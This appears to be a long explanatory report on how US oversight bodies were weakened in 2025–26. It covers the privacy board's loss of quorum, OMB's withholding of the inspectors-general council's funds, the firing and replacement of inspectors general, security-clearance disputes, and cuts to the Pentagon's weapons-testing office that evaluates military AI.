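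Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, arguing among other things that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent of the US government. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. The judges assessed the decision as of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it and all five PCLOB seats were filled, so companies cannot tell from the ruling whether the framework would pass the same test with a one-member board.

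The Commission must monitor American practice and can suspend its decision if protection deteriorates. A suspension, or a new lawsuit based on the removals, could greatly damage transatlantic business, but so far the damage is only a prediction. The evidence available to Europeans has already changed. They expected a review by a bipartisan board and received one from staff who needed the approval of a single member.

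### The 2026 debate over Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. On 2 April the staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information from the programme.

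The report also examined the FBI's searches of the collected messages for information about Americans, the most disputed part of the programme. The searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress tightened the rules in 2024. In the first months under the new rules, 98.5 per cent of searches complied with them. Staff welcomed the improvement but worried that paperwork and fear of punishment might deter agents from making searches that could reveal a threat. Searches involving sensitive subjects such as politicians, journalists and religious groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

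Supporters of the programme cited the report at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) argued that it made a strong case for renewal. Critics objected that it was the work of a single member. In Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", and Senator Ron Wyden urged people not to "fall for it". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described it as a solo publication by Williams.

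That description goes too far. Professional staff wrote the report, a board with a quorum had opened the project in December 2024, and many of the figures come from published government audits. The secret surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had also concluded in 2025 that the FBI's compliance was improving.

The critics have a stronger case against the report's judgements. Board members can disagree about whether a steep fall in searches is mainly good for privacy or mainly a danger to security. When the board published its previous report on Section 702, in 2023, Williams and another Republican member wrote a long separate statement that served as a minority report. In 2026 Williams was the only person whose approval counted, and no colleague was there to dissent. The board's news page also lists her op-ed in favour of renewal just before the report, so she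 had apparently taken a public position first.

Readers could easily mistake the staff's conclusions for the board's. The cover is labeled "staff report", and a footnote explains that no board with a quorum voted on it, but the text repeatedly introduces conclusions with "PCLOB assesses". Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the findings to the board and described the board as independent and bipartisan.

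It is much harder to show that the missing quorum changed any votes. In May 2025, Nextgov suggested that weaker oversight might strengthen calls to end the programme. The attacks on the report fit that prediction, but Wyden and the civil liberties groups had wanted tighter limits for years. By June 2026, lawmakers were also fighting over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported Senate Democrats' warnings that the appointment would make it harder to extend Section 702. Two weeks later, *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) confirmed that the appointment had derailed a vote.

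## How a watchdog can be starved of money

The privacy board's staff could keep writing reports while the board lacked a quorum because it still had money to pay them. In October 2025 the White House cut off funding for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the inspectors general and runs websites for 28 of their offices. Most of those sites went offline the same morning.

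### From request to spending

Money reaches an IG's office in four steps, and the executive branch can reduce or delay it at each one. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is involved in most of these steps.

| Step | Who acts | What the executive branch can do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | The IG, the agency head, then OMB and the president | Ask Congress for less than the IG wanted |
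| Appropriation | Congress | Veto the bill, or later ask Congress to cancel the money |
| Apportionment | OMB | Release the money late, in small instalments or with conditions |
| Spending | The IG's office | Cut staff through layoffs, buyouts and unfilled vacancies |

IGs have special protection only at the first step of the budget process, where Congress sees their original request and any objection they make to the president's figure. They must also list their training costs and their office's contribution to CIGIE. For fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026), TIGTA, the office that inspects the IRS, listed a total of $137.7 million, including $550,000 for training.

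Postal Times reported that the Postal Service's IG asked for $280.4 million for 2027 and the president's budget offered $241.5 million. Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that the Transportation Department's IG told Congress a 13 per cent cut would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. Such warnings may help, as Congress has not let IG funding fall on average since fiscal 2024, although the president has asked it to.

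Apportionment is OMB's release of money that Congress has already appropriated, usually by quarter or by activity. It ordinarily serves to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends. An agency may not spend money that OMB has not apportioned, and an official who knowingly does so commits a crime. OMB can also attach footnotes that limit how the agency may use the money. An IG has no right to formally object to Congress before OMB delays an apportionment, and can only complain afterwards.

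### What the Impoundment Control Act forbids

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had appropriated. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, he must release it. A president who only wants to postpone spending must notify Congress and have a permitted reason, such as preparing for an emergency or saving money through greater efficiency, and disagreement with the programme is not one.

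The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applied this rule to military aid for Ukraine. In the summer of 2019, OMB withheld about $214 million by issuing nine apportionment schedules with footnotes that made the money unavailable. After OMB had released the aid, GAO concluded that OMB had withheld it for a policy reason and had broken the law. GAO does accept some delays. It found no violation in a case from the same period, described by CREW (2025), a private ethics group, in which OMB held foreign aid money until it received up-to-date balances and released it shortly afterwards.

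The Act empowers the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to sue after giving Congress 25 days' notice. GAO has sued once in half a century, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling because the programme got its money back. Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated* adds that violations carry no penalties.

Others have tried to sue and mostly failed. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports that in August 2025 an appeals panel ruled 2–1, in a foreign aid case, that only GAO may sue under the Act. The panel later amended its opinion, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of aid frozen, finding that the government had made a sufficient early showing that the Act bars such suits. The order was provisional, but it will discourage challenges to similar withholdings.

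GAO is in a poor position to act alone. It called a lawsuit a "last resort" in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*. Government Executive (2025) reported that OMB's general counsel told GAO in May 2025 that the White House would cooperate only when this did not impede Trump's agenda. OMB also took its apportionment records offline that year, which GAO considered contrary to OMB's legal duty, but later restored them. House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget nearly in half and barring it from suing without Congress's approval, according to Federal News Network. In October 2026, fedbudgetguy's *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants* listed a report that some Republicans now wanted GAO to sue, but that GAO was no closer to having a permanent head.

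### The council loses its money

CIGIE looked well protected against a budget fight. According to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, it planned to spend $22.5 million that year but asked Congress for only $1.85 million. The rest would come from contributions by 72 IG offices and from training fees. The council keeps this money in an account that never expires. The dates in OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund Account* show that in each of the previous four years, OMB had approved the first release of funds in September, before the fiscal year began.

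On 16 September 2025 OMB approved a schedule that carried $27.9 million of the council's money into fiscal 2026. Later that month, it told the council that it had made a "policy decision" to withhold the year's funding. Tammy Hull, the council's acting chair and the Postal Service's IG, told Congress that OMB had done this "despite funds currently being available", according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*. Garcia and Raskin (2025), the senior Democrats on the House oversight and judiciary committees, put the sum at $28 million or more. The council closed on 1 October, the same day that much of the government shut down because Congress had not passed its spending bills, but the council already had money and did not need to close.

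OMB gave two explanations. In a statement in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*, its spokesperson accused IGs of corruption, partisanship and sometimes lying to the public, and said Americans would no longer fund this corruption. OMB staff gave Senate Republicans the impression that the decision might be part of a review of the council's activities.

Withholding the money during a review would have been easier to defend legally, because GAO had once accepted a brief delay to collect information. But OMB could have reviewed the council while it stayed open, and the public statement described an end to the funding, not a pause. If OMB withheld the money because it thought IGs were partisan, that was the kind of policy reason GAO had found unlawful in the Ukraine case.

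By the start of work on 1 October, most of the sites showed a single line giving "a lack of apportionment of funds" as the reason. POGO's *The Administration’s Latest Attack on Oversight* lists the IG pages of the Justice Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency among those that disappeared. Oversight.gov, the council's archive of more than 34,000 IG reports, also went down. Many of the sites had carried instructions for reporting waste and abuse through hotlines. The Veterans Affairs hotline, whose site the council also hosted, receives 30,000 to 40,000 contacts a year. A few offices put up emergency pages. Defense One (2025) found that the IG for the Architect of the Capitol, the official who looks after the Capitol's buildings, could offer only hotline details.

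The council also prepared to furlough 25 employees, according to *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog group* (Bogardus, 2025). It had employed 31 people the year before, not counting the staff of its pandemic spending committee. Without those 25 employees, it could not train IG staff or support the committee that investigates misconduct by IGs. OMB said some IGs were corrupt, which would be a reason to keep funding that committee's work.

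Cleared oversight suffered mainly because people who wanted to report a problem had more trouble finding out how. The council does not inspect secret programmes itself, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's IG did not need the council's money to read classified files.

### What Congress recovered

Two Republicans, Collins and Grassley, had the most influence. They chair the Senate's appropriations and judiciary committees, and both had backed the 2008 law that created CIGIE. Collins's committee also writes the spending bills that the administration needs. On 29 September they wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, to ask who had made the decision, on what legal authority, and why any review required the council to stop work (Collins and Grassley, 2025).

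OMB first released the money for the pandemic committee, then on 18 November released $4.3 million to the council itself for salaries, expenses and legally required payments until 30 January 2026. It postponed the remaining $23.3 million to fiscal 2027 (OMB, 2025). Grassley said that OMB would also carry out a "programmatic review" of the council, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

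OMB then released money one quarter at a time. The totals below leave out $4.6 million that only passes through the council's account to the pandemic committee.

| Schedule for fiscal 2026 | Usable by the council, running total | Postponed to fiscal 2027 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 November 2025 | $4.3 million | $23.3 million | OMB |
| Second | $7.4 million | $22.1 million | OpenOMB |
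| Third | $12.2 million | $37.2 million | OpenOMB |
| Fourth | $14.4 million | $36.4 million | OpenOMB |

The postponed sum jumped in the third schedule because OMB added the year's new contributions and appropriations to the account. Large postponements are normal for this fund, so the $36.4 million does not measure what the council lost. A better comparison is the final schedule for 2025, which made $19.0 million usable, according to OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*. The council had about a quarter less than that to use in 2026.

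The change in timing may matter more than the smaller total. In 2025 OMB divided the council's money by activity, with separate sums for administration, training and Oversight.gov. In 2026 it divided most of the money by quarter, and the third schedule still listed no money for the last quarter. A manager who does not know whether OMB will release money for the summer will hesitate to hire or sign a long contract.

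By late 2026 the council was open again but might not survive. Shortly before the August recess, the House oversight committee approved a bill to abolish it and give its duties to OMB. The full House had not scheduled a vote when American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) appeared on 24 September. The bill's supporters have a legitimate complaint, since House Oversight Committee (2026) correspondence cites a GAO finding that the council's misconduct committee regularly failed to send Congress required updates on investigations lasting more than 150 days. But Congress could fix late reporting without giving the IGs' training and standards to OMB, which had just withheld the council's money. In a letter POGO (2026) published, former IGs asked Congress to reject the bill and reform the council instead.

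### Budgets and staff from 2025 to 2027

The administration has so far cut IG staff more than IG budgets. Piper, writing for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit critical of the administration's workforce policies, calculated that the average cabinet department's IG office lost 10 per cent of its staff in Trump's first year back in office. The administration projects a further 9 per cent drop. For 2027, Trump asked Congress to give these offices 12 per cent less on average than they received in 2024, with cuts of 28 per cent at Justice and Interior.

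The main operating budget of the Energy Department's IG rose from $86 million in 2025 to $90 million in 2026, but its staff fell from 355 to 272, according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The 2027 request would reduce the budget to $77.4 million and the staff to 237. The executive branch can cut an office's staff without a vote in Congress, as the Secretary of Defense did at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025.

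The Defense Department's IG has done better than most. The office had $521.9 million in total resources for fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Office of the Inspector General*, and the 2027 request is 6 per cent below its 2024 funding. But the 2026 money, unlike the council's, is available for only one year. OMB (2026) approved a schedule for it on 24 February 2026. If OMB held back part of the money until the end of September, the IG could no longer spend that part on new work, even if a court later found the delay unlawful.

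Piper points out that the Defense IG was a recently confirmed Trump appointee, while the five offices facing the deepest combined cuts had no permanent head and no nominee. The pattern may be deliberate, as Piper believes, or acting IGs may have less standing to argue with OMB over a budget.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the IGs of the CIA, the National Security Agency and most other intelligence agencies, because Congress funds them through a classified budget. The committees that approve that budget can see a cut, but reporters and former IGs cannot campaign against one they do not know about. *House Report 119-236* covers the public spending bill that funds the privacy board, but the rule that makes the president show an IG's original request does not apply to the board.

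### How defunding differs from firing

To fire an IG lawfully, the president must give Congress detailed reasons specific to that person. OMB can withhold an apportionment without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and its single decision in September 2025 affected 28 offices. The council's legal powers and its members' posts did not change, so OMB did not have to defend a removal or find a successor.

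A funding cutoff is also harder to resist than a firing. Phyllis Fong could return to her desk at the Agriculture Department after Trump fired her, but a council manager who kept spending unapportioned money would have risked prosecution.

A fired official can go to court to claim lost salary or a right to the post. Furloughed employees can usually challenge their own furlough, but doing so would probably not let them contest OMB's decision to withhold the watchdog's money. A direct challenge to the withholding looks weak because of the Supreme Court's provisional order on foreign aid, and the comptroller general has no duty to sue on the employees' behalf.

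Congress can reverse defunding more easily than firings, which is a disadvantage for a president. Collins and Grassley got some of the council's money back in seven weeks, but Grassley's letter about the fired IGs received no answer, and none of the eight who sued has returned to office. OMB has to deal with the appropriations committees every year, and its public schedules show what money it has released.

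The council had both multi-year money and fees, and OMB stopped it anyway, so neither looks like a reliable remedy. A watchdog with cleared staff would also take longer to recover from a seven-week closure, because replacements for any analysts who left would need clearances.

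## Replacement, loss of access, and what happened to the work

An inspector general's staff keep working after the president fires their chief, so their work depends heavily on who takes over. At the Defense Department, Robert Storch's former deputy ran his office for most of 2025 and went on to publish a report criticising the Secretary. At Veterans Affairs, a former adviser to the department's secretary was in charge of the inspector general's office by the autumn.

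### Who may act as inspector general

The Vacancies Act of 1998 governs most temporary appointments to posts that require Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* explains that the "first assistant", often the deputy, takes over automatically. The president may instead choose an official the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. These rules once let a president put a department's own official in charge of auditing it. In 2020 Trump made Howard Elliott acting IG of the Transportation Department while Elliott was still running the department's pipeline safety agency.

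Congress ended that option in 2022. A U.S. Senate committee report explained that the bill required acting IGs to come from the senior ranks of the watchdog offices to protect IGs' independence. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the first assistant is now whoever the departing IG designated in writing before the vacancy. If the IG designated nobody, the principal deputy takes over. A fired IG may therefore have chosen the temporary successor.

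The president can choose a different acting IG, but only from among senior employees of an IG's office at any agency, who must normally have worked in such an office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. He must give Congress 30 days' notice and explain why he is replacing the person already doing the job, who stays in charge during that period. President Biden replaced the Commerce Department's acting IG in 2024, one of the first tests of the new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024). The U.S. Code has a matching provision for the CIA's IG.

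The 2022 rules apply when an IG "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and do not mention firing. A president could argue that the rules therefore leave him free to choose anyone after a firing. But the general Vacancies Act uses the same phrase, so the argument would also weaken his authority to fill the post temporarily under that law. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the Vacancies Act voids certain official acts by people serving unlawfully but exempts Senate-confirmed IG posts from that penalty.

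Acting officials may normally serve for 210 days. They may also serve while a first or second nomination is before the Senate, and for another 210 days if it fails, as GAO's *Department of Defense, Office of Inspector General* (2022) sets out. A new president gets roughly 90 extra days for vacancies that arise around the inauguration, so an acting IG who took over on 24 January 2025 could have served until late November without a nominee. A president who nominates nobody within 210 days must explain why to congressional committees, and again by 1 June each year, according to PolicyRisk's *Presidential Explanation of Failure to Nominate an Inspector General*.

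Long IG vacancies predate Trump's second term. The Defense Department had no confirmed IG for nearly seven years before Storch took office in December 2022. Acting IGs may lack the removal protections of confirmed ones (Congressional Research Service, 2023). An acting IG who hopes to keep the job therefore has a reason not to annoy the White House, though a career deputy who does not want the permanent post may be freer to act independently.

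### The successors

| Office | Successor | Earlier career | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Cheryl Mason | Chaired the department's benefits appeals board, then advised its secretary | Summer 2025 |
| Intelligence community | Christopher Fox | Aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence | October 2025 |
| Defense | Platte Moring | Lawyer and Army veteran | December 2025 |
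| Labor | Anthony D'Esposito | New York police detective, then Republican member of Congress | December 2025 |

The nominations of Mason and D'Esposito advanced in the Senate in June 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Senate had already confirmed Mason by the time Judge Reyes ruled against the fired IGs that September, CBS News reported. Fox's predecessor, Thomas Monheim, was not one of the IGs Trump fired in January. He had left at the start of that month, before the inauguration, and Tamara Johnson had been acting IG since then.

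Democrats objected most strongly to nominees who had just worked for the people they would investigate. Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, opposed Mason partly for that reason, and Fox's work for Gabbard raised the same concern. D'Esposito had lost his House seat only in November 2024, and critics doubted he could be nonpartisan so soon after.

The administration responded that the inspectors general it fired had been the partisan ones. At the time of the firings, the White House said it was making room for qualified people who would uphold the rule of law, and Trump told reporters he would put in good people.

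A political career does not disqualify anyone. The law lists investigation among the qualifying fields for IGs, so a former detective can qualify. Mason knew the veterans' benefits system from running its appeals board. The objection about recent service is more serious, because an adviser who helped shape a department's policies cannot easily audit them a few months later. A rule requiring a two-year gap between working for an agency's leadership and becoming its IG would have excluded Mason and Fox but not D'Esposito.

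How these IGs behave in office matters more than their backgrounds, and some early evidence is reassuring. In January 2026, as D'Esposito was starting at the Labor Department, the press reported on an investigation by the department's IG office into Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer's conduct. She denied wrongdoing.

The Senate confirmed more nominees to oversight posts in the summer of 2026. Newhouse (2026) noted in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* that several of them would lead agencies the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

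### Keeping the post but losing the files

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, after the White House emailed the IGs in January 2025, the agency heads carried out the firings by cutting off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings. Losing that access would have stopped their work whether or not the firings were lawful. An agency could also stop a watchdog's work this way without a firing.

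Title 5 of the U.S. Code restricts the removal, transfer and suspension of an IG, but its original removal clause does not prohibit other lawful personnel actions. The statute does not settle whether an agency can suspend an IG's security clearance without notifying Congress. An agency might argue that the suspension is one of these other actions and requires no notice. The IG could reply that an official barred from reading the files is effectively on leave, which only the president can order and which normally requires 15 days' notice.

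Agencies can also refuse particular requests for information. In August 2026, Government Executive reported that a federal watchdog had produced new figures on the size of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, but that agencies had refused to turn over information and many details remained unknown. A reviewer of unclassified work can often fill such gaps from interviews or public records, but a refusal may end the inquiry when the records are secret.

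### What courts will review

The executive branch has recently revoked clearances in batches. In August 2025 the administration said it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney who represented*. An earlier presidential memorandum had named Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Zaid represented the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

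The leading precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A civilian Navy employee lost his clearance because of past criminal convictions and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Supreme Court held that the board had no authority to review the substance of the decision. Granting a clearance requires predicting whether someone will betray secrets, and judges have little basis for making that prediction.

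Scholars and judges disagree about how far *Egan* reaches. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, from a Stanford Law Review symposium, argues that courts and officials often misunderstand the decision, which concerned the powers Congress had given to one board. The same year as *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. Yet the D.C. Circuit has read *Egan* broadly. In 2024, Judge Katsas's opinion in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* held that *Egan* barred both the constitutional and the statutory claims of an FBI employee who lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests. Lee had said that the real reasons were his race, national origin and speech.

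Zaid's lawyers argue that he received no individual assessment (Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues, 2026, *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid*). The usual process requires trained staff to assess the "whole person" under 13 headings, such as foreign influence, finances and handling of protected information. The lawyers rely on a 1993 case in which the D.C. Circuit said that courts may review whether the government's methods of deciding on clearances are constitutional, even if they may not review the clearance decisions themselves.

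Judge Amir Ali accepted this argument in December 2025. The government had given no reason for the revocation other than Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. Ali's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) starts from the principle that officials may not use their power to punish speech, including criticism of the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, he found that Zaid would probably succeed on his free speech and due process claims, and that the revocation interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The order took effect on 13 January 2026. The government said it would comply while it appealed, but Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported that it left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons.

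The government argues on appeal that, under *Egan*, courts cannot review any part of the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* reports the government's complaint that Ali had overridden the president's judgement on national security. At the hearing on 14 May 2026, the government's lawyer said that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had acted because of someone's religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

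Zaid could still lose, even though that position sounds extreme. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in Lee's case is broad, and it binds the three judges unless they can distinguish it. James Pearce, a former prosecutor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*, said that the Justice Department considers its case against Zaid much stronger than its defence of Trump's orders against four law firms, which the same panel heard that day. The panel has two Obama appointees and one Trump appointee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The appeal was still pending when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket on 22 July.

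Even a win for Zaid would do little to protect most official watchdogs. The government lost in the district court because it skipped the individual assessment and barely disguised its motive. An agency that assessed one troublesome reviewer under the 13 headings and cited a foreign contact would be in a position much more like the FBI's in Lee's case. Zaid also spoke as a private lawyer, while an IG's report would probably count as speech made as part of a public employee's official duties, which the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect.

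Other courts have left slightly more room for challenges. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Homeland Security employee but held that *Egan* does not remove a court's jurisdiction (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). The government can therefore lose the defence by failing to raise it. In July a divided Fourth Circuit panel ruled that intelligence officers dismissed over their diversity-related assignments must be allowed to appeal (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government has asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). A right to appeal inside an agency is useful, but the agency still makes the decision.

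### The Signal review

The best evidence that oversight continued after the firings comes from the Defense Department. In March 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth told other senior officials in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, when American aircraft would strike targets in Yemen. Someone had added the editor of The Atlantic to it by mistake, and the magazine published the messages. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the department's IG to investigate.

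Steven Stebbins, the acting IG and previously Storch's principal deputy, opened the review on 3 April and published an unclassified version of his report on 4 December. Hegseth had sent details of the strikes from his personal phone two to four hours beforehand, and they matched information that military commanders had marked secret. Stebbins concluded that sending them broke department policy and could have endangered pilots and the mission, but he accepted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information. Hegseth's spokesman called the report a total exoneration, despite its finding that Hegseth had broken policy.

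Hegseth refused an interview and sent a written statement instead, and the investigators had to rely partly on the messages The Atlantic had published. But he did not stop the review, although the law lets a Secretary of Defense forbid IG audits on certain subjects, including operational plans, which this review covered.

Stebbins's report strongly suggests that the January firings did not end independent oversight at the Pentagon. As acting IG, Stebbins had less job security than Storch, yet he criticised Hegseth, his supervisor. The 2022 rules may have helped, since they favoured a deputy from the IG's office over an official from Hegseth's staff for the acting post.

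It was also an unusually favourable case. The public already knew what had happened, a magazine had published the most important evidence, and a senior senator from the president's own party had asked for the review. To forbid it, Hegseth would have had to give Congress his reasons. An audit of a secret programme that no journalist has heard about would have none of these advantages. Moring, the permanent successor, took over after the Senate confirmed him later that month, so the report is evidence about the deputy who filled the gap but provides little evidence about Moring.

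### A complaint about the director of national intelligence

In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Gabbard with the intelligence community's IG. The complaint had still not reached Congress when The Wall Street Journal reported on it in February 2026. Fox then took it to senior members of Congress.

By law, the IG has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint appears credible. If it does, the director has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Johnson, the acting IG, judged one of the main allegations not credible and could not reach a conclusion on the other. An employee whose complaint is not found credible may still go to the committees, but must first obtain instructions, through the IG, on how to protect the secrets involved. Those instructions come from the director, who was the subject of this complaint.

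The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of blocking the complaint. Her office called the allegations baseless, and Fox attributed the delay to the sensitivity of the material, the autumn government shutdown and leadership changes. These explanations may account for some of the eight months. They also show how a change of IG can slow a case even if nobody intends it to.

The obvious comparison is the complaint that Zaid's client filed in 2019, during Trump's first term. The IG at the time, Michael Atkinson, found it urgent and credible within the 14 days, but the acting director withheld it from Congress. Atkinson told the committees that it existed, and they received it about six weeks after the employee filed it. Trump fired Atkinson the following year.

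Two complaints are not enough to establish a trend, and Johnson's doubts about the allegations make the second a weaker test of the office's independence. But both show that the director's control over the last step matters a great deal. Atkinson got around that control by alerting Congress, which an IG who had recently worked for the director might be less willing to do.

### What reports can and cannot measure

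The effect of the firings is hard to measure by counting reports before and after January 2025. The IGs' regular reports to Congress cover six-month periods ending on 31 March and 30 September, so the first period entirely after the firings is April to September 2025. But a large audit can take a year or more, so many of the reports in that period came from work that the fired IGs had started. Any decline caused by new leadership would show up more clearly in 2026, when it would be difficult to separate from the effect of the staff cuts.

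Counts are even less useful for investigations that an IG drops. Offices often do not announce when they open an inquiry, so the public may never learn that one has closed. An IG can also avoid a sensitive subject from the start, which leaves no unfinished case to find. The firings gave other IGs a reason to be careful. In February 2025 the administration dismissed Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development, the day after his office published a warning that the freeze on foreign aid was putting hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of food at risk.

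A public count of an IG's reports may rise even as the office's classified work falls. IGs must post their recommendations online within three days of sending the final version to the agency, but the U.S. Code does not let them disclose anything that another law protects. Suppose an office completes 100 reports in each of two years, and 20 are too secret to list in the first year but only five in the second. Outsiders would see the public total rise from 80 to 95 and think the office had become more productive, although its secret work had fallen by three-quarters.

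Congress's intelligence and armed services committees can see the classified reports, so they could compare how many reviews of secret programmes each office starts and finishes, how often an agency refuses it a file, and how long urgent complaints take to arrive. They could publish the totals without naming any programme. If the totals fell sharply, the public would at least know that something had changed.

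## How exposed today's evaluators of military AI are

Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, AI-powered software for analysing intelligence and running operations. In the early days of the war with Iran, it helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession. By September 2026 the Defense Department was also using it for logistics, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Five US bodies review, or could review, such systems with cleared staff. Only one specialises in AI, and it mainly tests commercial models.

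### The five bodies compared

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of weapons for the Secretary of Defense and Congress. DOT&E also refers to the director's office. The Defense Department's IG can audit AI programmes like any others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced AI models. GAO reviews weapons programmes for Congress. Federally funded research centres are private organisations, mostly nonprofit, that do technical work for particular agencies under long-term contracts. The table uses the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which supports DOT&E, as the example.

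| | DOT&E | Defense IG | CAISI | GAO | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Title 10 | Title 5 | No statute of its own | Title 31 | Contract |
| Who appoints the head | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | Commerce Department | President, with Senate consent | IDA's trustees |
| Who can remove the head | President, who must tell Congress why | President, after 30 days' notice with reasons | Commerce Department | Congress, for stated causes or by impeachment | IDA's trustees |
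| Who controls the money | Congress, the Secretary and OMB | Congress and OMB | Congress, Commerce and OMB | Congress | The agencies that hire it |
| Quorum | None | None | None | None | None for its analysts' work |
| Source of access | Legal right to Defense Department records | Legal right, but the Secretary can forbid some audits | AI companies' consent | Legal right, weaker for intelligence | Defense Department |
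| Published in 2025–26 | Annual report that treats AI as a testing challenge | Signal review, not about AI | Reports on some AI models, until they stopped | Reviews of weapons testing, not specific to AI | Analysis for DOT&E |

All five have a single head, so nobody can disable them by removing board members, as Trump did at the privacy board. GAO's head, the comptroller general, has the most secure post, with a 15-year term that the president cannot end alone.

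On paper, DOT&E is also well protected. Title 10 lets the director see any Defense Department record the work requires and report to the Secretary without going through other officials. It also bars full production of a major weapon until the director has reported on its tests, a step that CBS News describes as a sign-off. The president can remove the director at any time and must give Congress the reasons, but does not have to wait 30 days. Title 10 also entitles the director to "sufficient" staff but sets no number, so the Secretary of Defense could decide what was sufficient.

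### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. He put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge and told him to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The order also ended all contractor support within seven days. Quade could ask for contractors again after a 60-day "acclimation period", according to *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*.

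Hegseth said an internal review had found functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his claim that the reorganisation supported an "America First" defence strategy. He expected it to save $300 million a year, more than four-fifths of the about $350 million Congress had given the office for fiscal 2025.

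Critics replied that bad weapons cost more than testers do. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Hegseth in a letter that the cuts would lead to deaths and waste money (Senator Warren's office, 2025). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said that new weapons might reach the field faster but without an essential independent check. Former DOT&E officials did agree with Hegseth that the testing system needed reform.

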